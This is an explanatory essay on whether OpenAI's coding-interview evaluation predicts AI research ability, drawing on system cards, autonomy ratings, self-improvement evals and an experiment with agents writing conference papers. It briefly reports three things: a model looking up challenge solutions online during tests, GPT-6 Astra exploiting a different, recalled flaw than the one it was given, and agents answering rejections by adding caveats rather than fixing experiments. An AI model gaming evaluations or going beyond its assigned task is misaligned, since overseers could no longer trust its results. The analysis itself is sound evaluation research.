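| deep research | 79% | 30 points above o1 | not stated |
| o3 | "near-perfect" | 44% | 18% |
| o4-mini | "near-perfect" | 39% | 24% |

o3-mini had the most extreme result, 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model followed instructions poorly and was confused about how to call its tools. It often tried to use a made-up "bash" tool instead of Python, despite repeated examples and corrections, so the 0% is poor evidence about whether it could write the code changes. A nearly final version of the model, using a different set of in-house tools, solved 61% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

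But this explanation does not make the interview a good predictor of research ability. Interviewers can safely assume that an engineer who passes a coding interview won't then spend days trying to open a program that isn't installed, but OpenAI could not assume this about o3-mini.

o3 provides a fairer comparison, because OpenAI reported that it was better at using tools and following instructions. It solved nearly all the interview problems and failed 56% of the pull requests. Some of those failures may come from tests that reject a reasonable alternative solution, and OpenAI published no score for its own engineers attempting one another's changes, so 100% may not be a realistic target. The gap is still large. Even a pull request is a long way from research, since somebody has already decided that the change is worth making and described it.

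The tests also rank the models differently. Deep research scored 13 points below o3-mini on interview coding, yet OpenAI reported that it did best of the models compared on OpenAI PRs. o3 did worse than o1 on PaperBench but better on interview coding. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions from Kaggle, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when it had ten attempts at each. That was more than 10 points better than o3-mini, which beat every o1 model on interview coding.

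Another of OpenAI's tests comes a little closer to measuring judgement. In the management half of SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs, a model reads several proposed fixes for a problem and has to pick the best. Each job is worth the fee that the original freelancer received. o1 earned $137,125 on these tasks. o4-mini earned at most $14,250, often because it misidentified the cause of the bug, even though it had a near-perfect score on the coding interview.

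These results cover only a few models, which OpenAI tested with different tools and settings, and the interview has just 18 coding problems. This is too little data for a useful estimate of the correlation between interview and pull request scores. The results do show that a model can score above 90% on the interview and still fail most or all of the pull requests.

### Leaked questions

A model can also do well on an interview question because it has seen the answer. OpenAI had to consider this more carefully for deep research because it can browse the web. OpenAI classed both interview sets as uncontaminated, but acknowledged that some of its technical interview questions might have leaked online. This is plausible, because anyone who has taken the interview could post them.

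OpenAI's evidence against a serious leak is that browsing added only 2 points on multiple choice and none on coding. Online answers were a bigger problem on published hacking challenges. Deep research's success rate on the university-level challenges fell from 56.8% to 39% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

The comparison eases the concern that a model looks up answers during the test. It cannot detect answers learned in training, which would raise the model's score with or without browsing. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, showed this kind of memory in a test of whether it could exploit a given software flaw. It failed with that flaw, then recalled a different published one and used it to break in.

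Leaks probably don't explain most of the rise in interview scores, since models improved over the same period at many tasks whose answers were not online. For example, deep research beat o1 by 30 points on OpenAI PRs, where the code is private. But similar practice problems are common online, and a model may have learned the style of the questions without seeing any of them. Human applicants prepare in the same way, but much less thoroughly.

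### What the scores were good for

OpenAI's o3-mini was the first model to be rated Medium for Model Autonomy, because of its performance on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI ruled out a High rating because o3-mini did badly on tests closer to real research. Its published reasons for the rating do not mention the model's 92% interview score.

The best case for the test is that it was an easy and private way to rule models out. A model that fails one-hour problems, even with unit tests supplied, is very unlikely to manage a month of research. The test can serve this purpose even if passing it doesn't predict success on longer work.

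Even using the interview only to rule models out has limits. Deep research's score of 79% was low only compared with other models' scores, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that the model was worse than o3-mini at an engineer's work. OpenAI also warned that all its results are lower bounds, because better prompts or tools might improve a model's performance. The interview can rule models out only while some of them fail it, and by April 2025 OpenAI's newest models no longer failed the coding half.

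### What OpenAI measures now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, contains five tests of AI Self-improvement that OpenAI had introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted realistic tasks that a model carries out from start to finish. It also had trouble with two older tests, because Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated and some OPQA problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions.

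The new test most relevant to a research engineer's job consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers needed hours or days to fix each one. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI said was below its indicative threshold for High. Unlike the interview questions, these bugs require searching a large codebase and working out why an experiment went wrong.

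The other four tests cover different parts of the work:

- **KernelGen 1P:** the model writes and speeds up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT:** the model tries to shorten the training of a small language model on a single chip. A score of 100% would mean training in no time at all, and the best human solution scores 72.38%.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** the model has five hours to improve a small pretrained model, including choosing the data and the training method.
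- **MLE-Bench Revised:** the model enters 72 machine-learning competitions, some of them from 2025 and 2026.

All four have a metric to improve, and each of the 41 bugs has a known fix. OpenAI noted that Astra's NanoGPT result does not show that the model could design and run training at the scale of a frontier model.

OpenAI has also begun to measure the work agents do inside the company. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

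This is evidence about actual research, which no interview question can provide, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that it is unclear how easily counted quantities, such as the amount of code written, relate to research progress. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had also needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and OpenAI wrote that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

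### Criticism from outside

There seems to be little published criticism of the interview questions themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about the version of o1 that OpenAI tested applies to the questions, but he made it about all the tests in the o1 system card.

OpenAI's wider claims about automating research have attracted more comment. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had itself set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and announced the result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected to reading the figure of 3.1 as the number of researchers replaced, because it shows only how much work OpenAI hands to agents. Both points are fair, although OpenAI had published its definition and most of the qualifications.

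In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raised the deeper objection that most tests of automated research have a fixed score to improve. Such tests leave out choosing the hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed. The objection applies even more strongly to the interview questions, though the paper was not about them.

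### Agents on an unsolved research question

Kirgis and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference, but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to specialised chips. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

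The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only by repairing a fault in the agent software, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their co-authors beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

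The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both had access to an AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

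An agent like this would probably do very well in OpenAI's coding interview, but its failures were in judgement and persistence, which the interview doesn't test. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can pass the interview without being able to do research.

The study also covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and had their own preferred answers to the questions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't fully explain them. They have not yet reported results for Astra, which OpenAI released afterwards.

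How much the failures matter for self-improvement depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving results on well-specified measures. If most progress comes from the latter, agents that can do the engineering could speed it up a great deal, even without good research ideas of their own.
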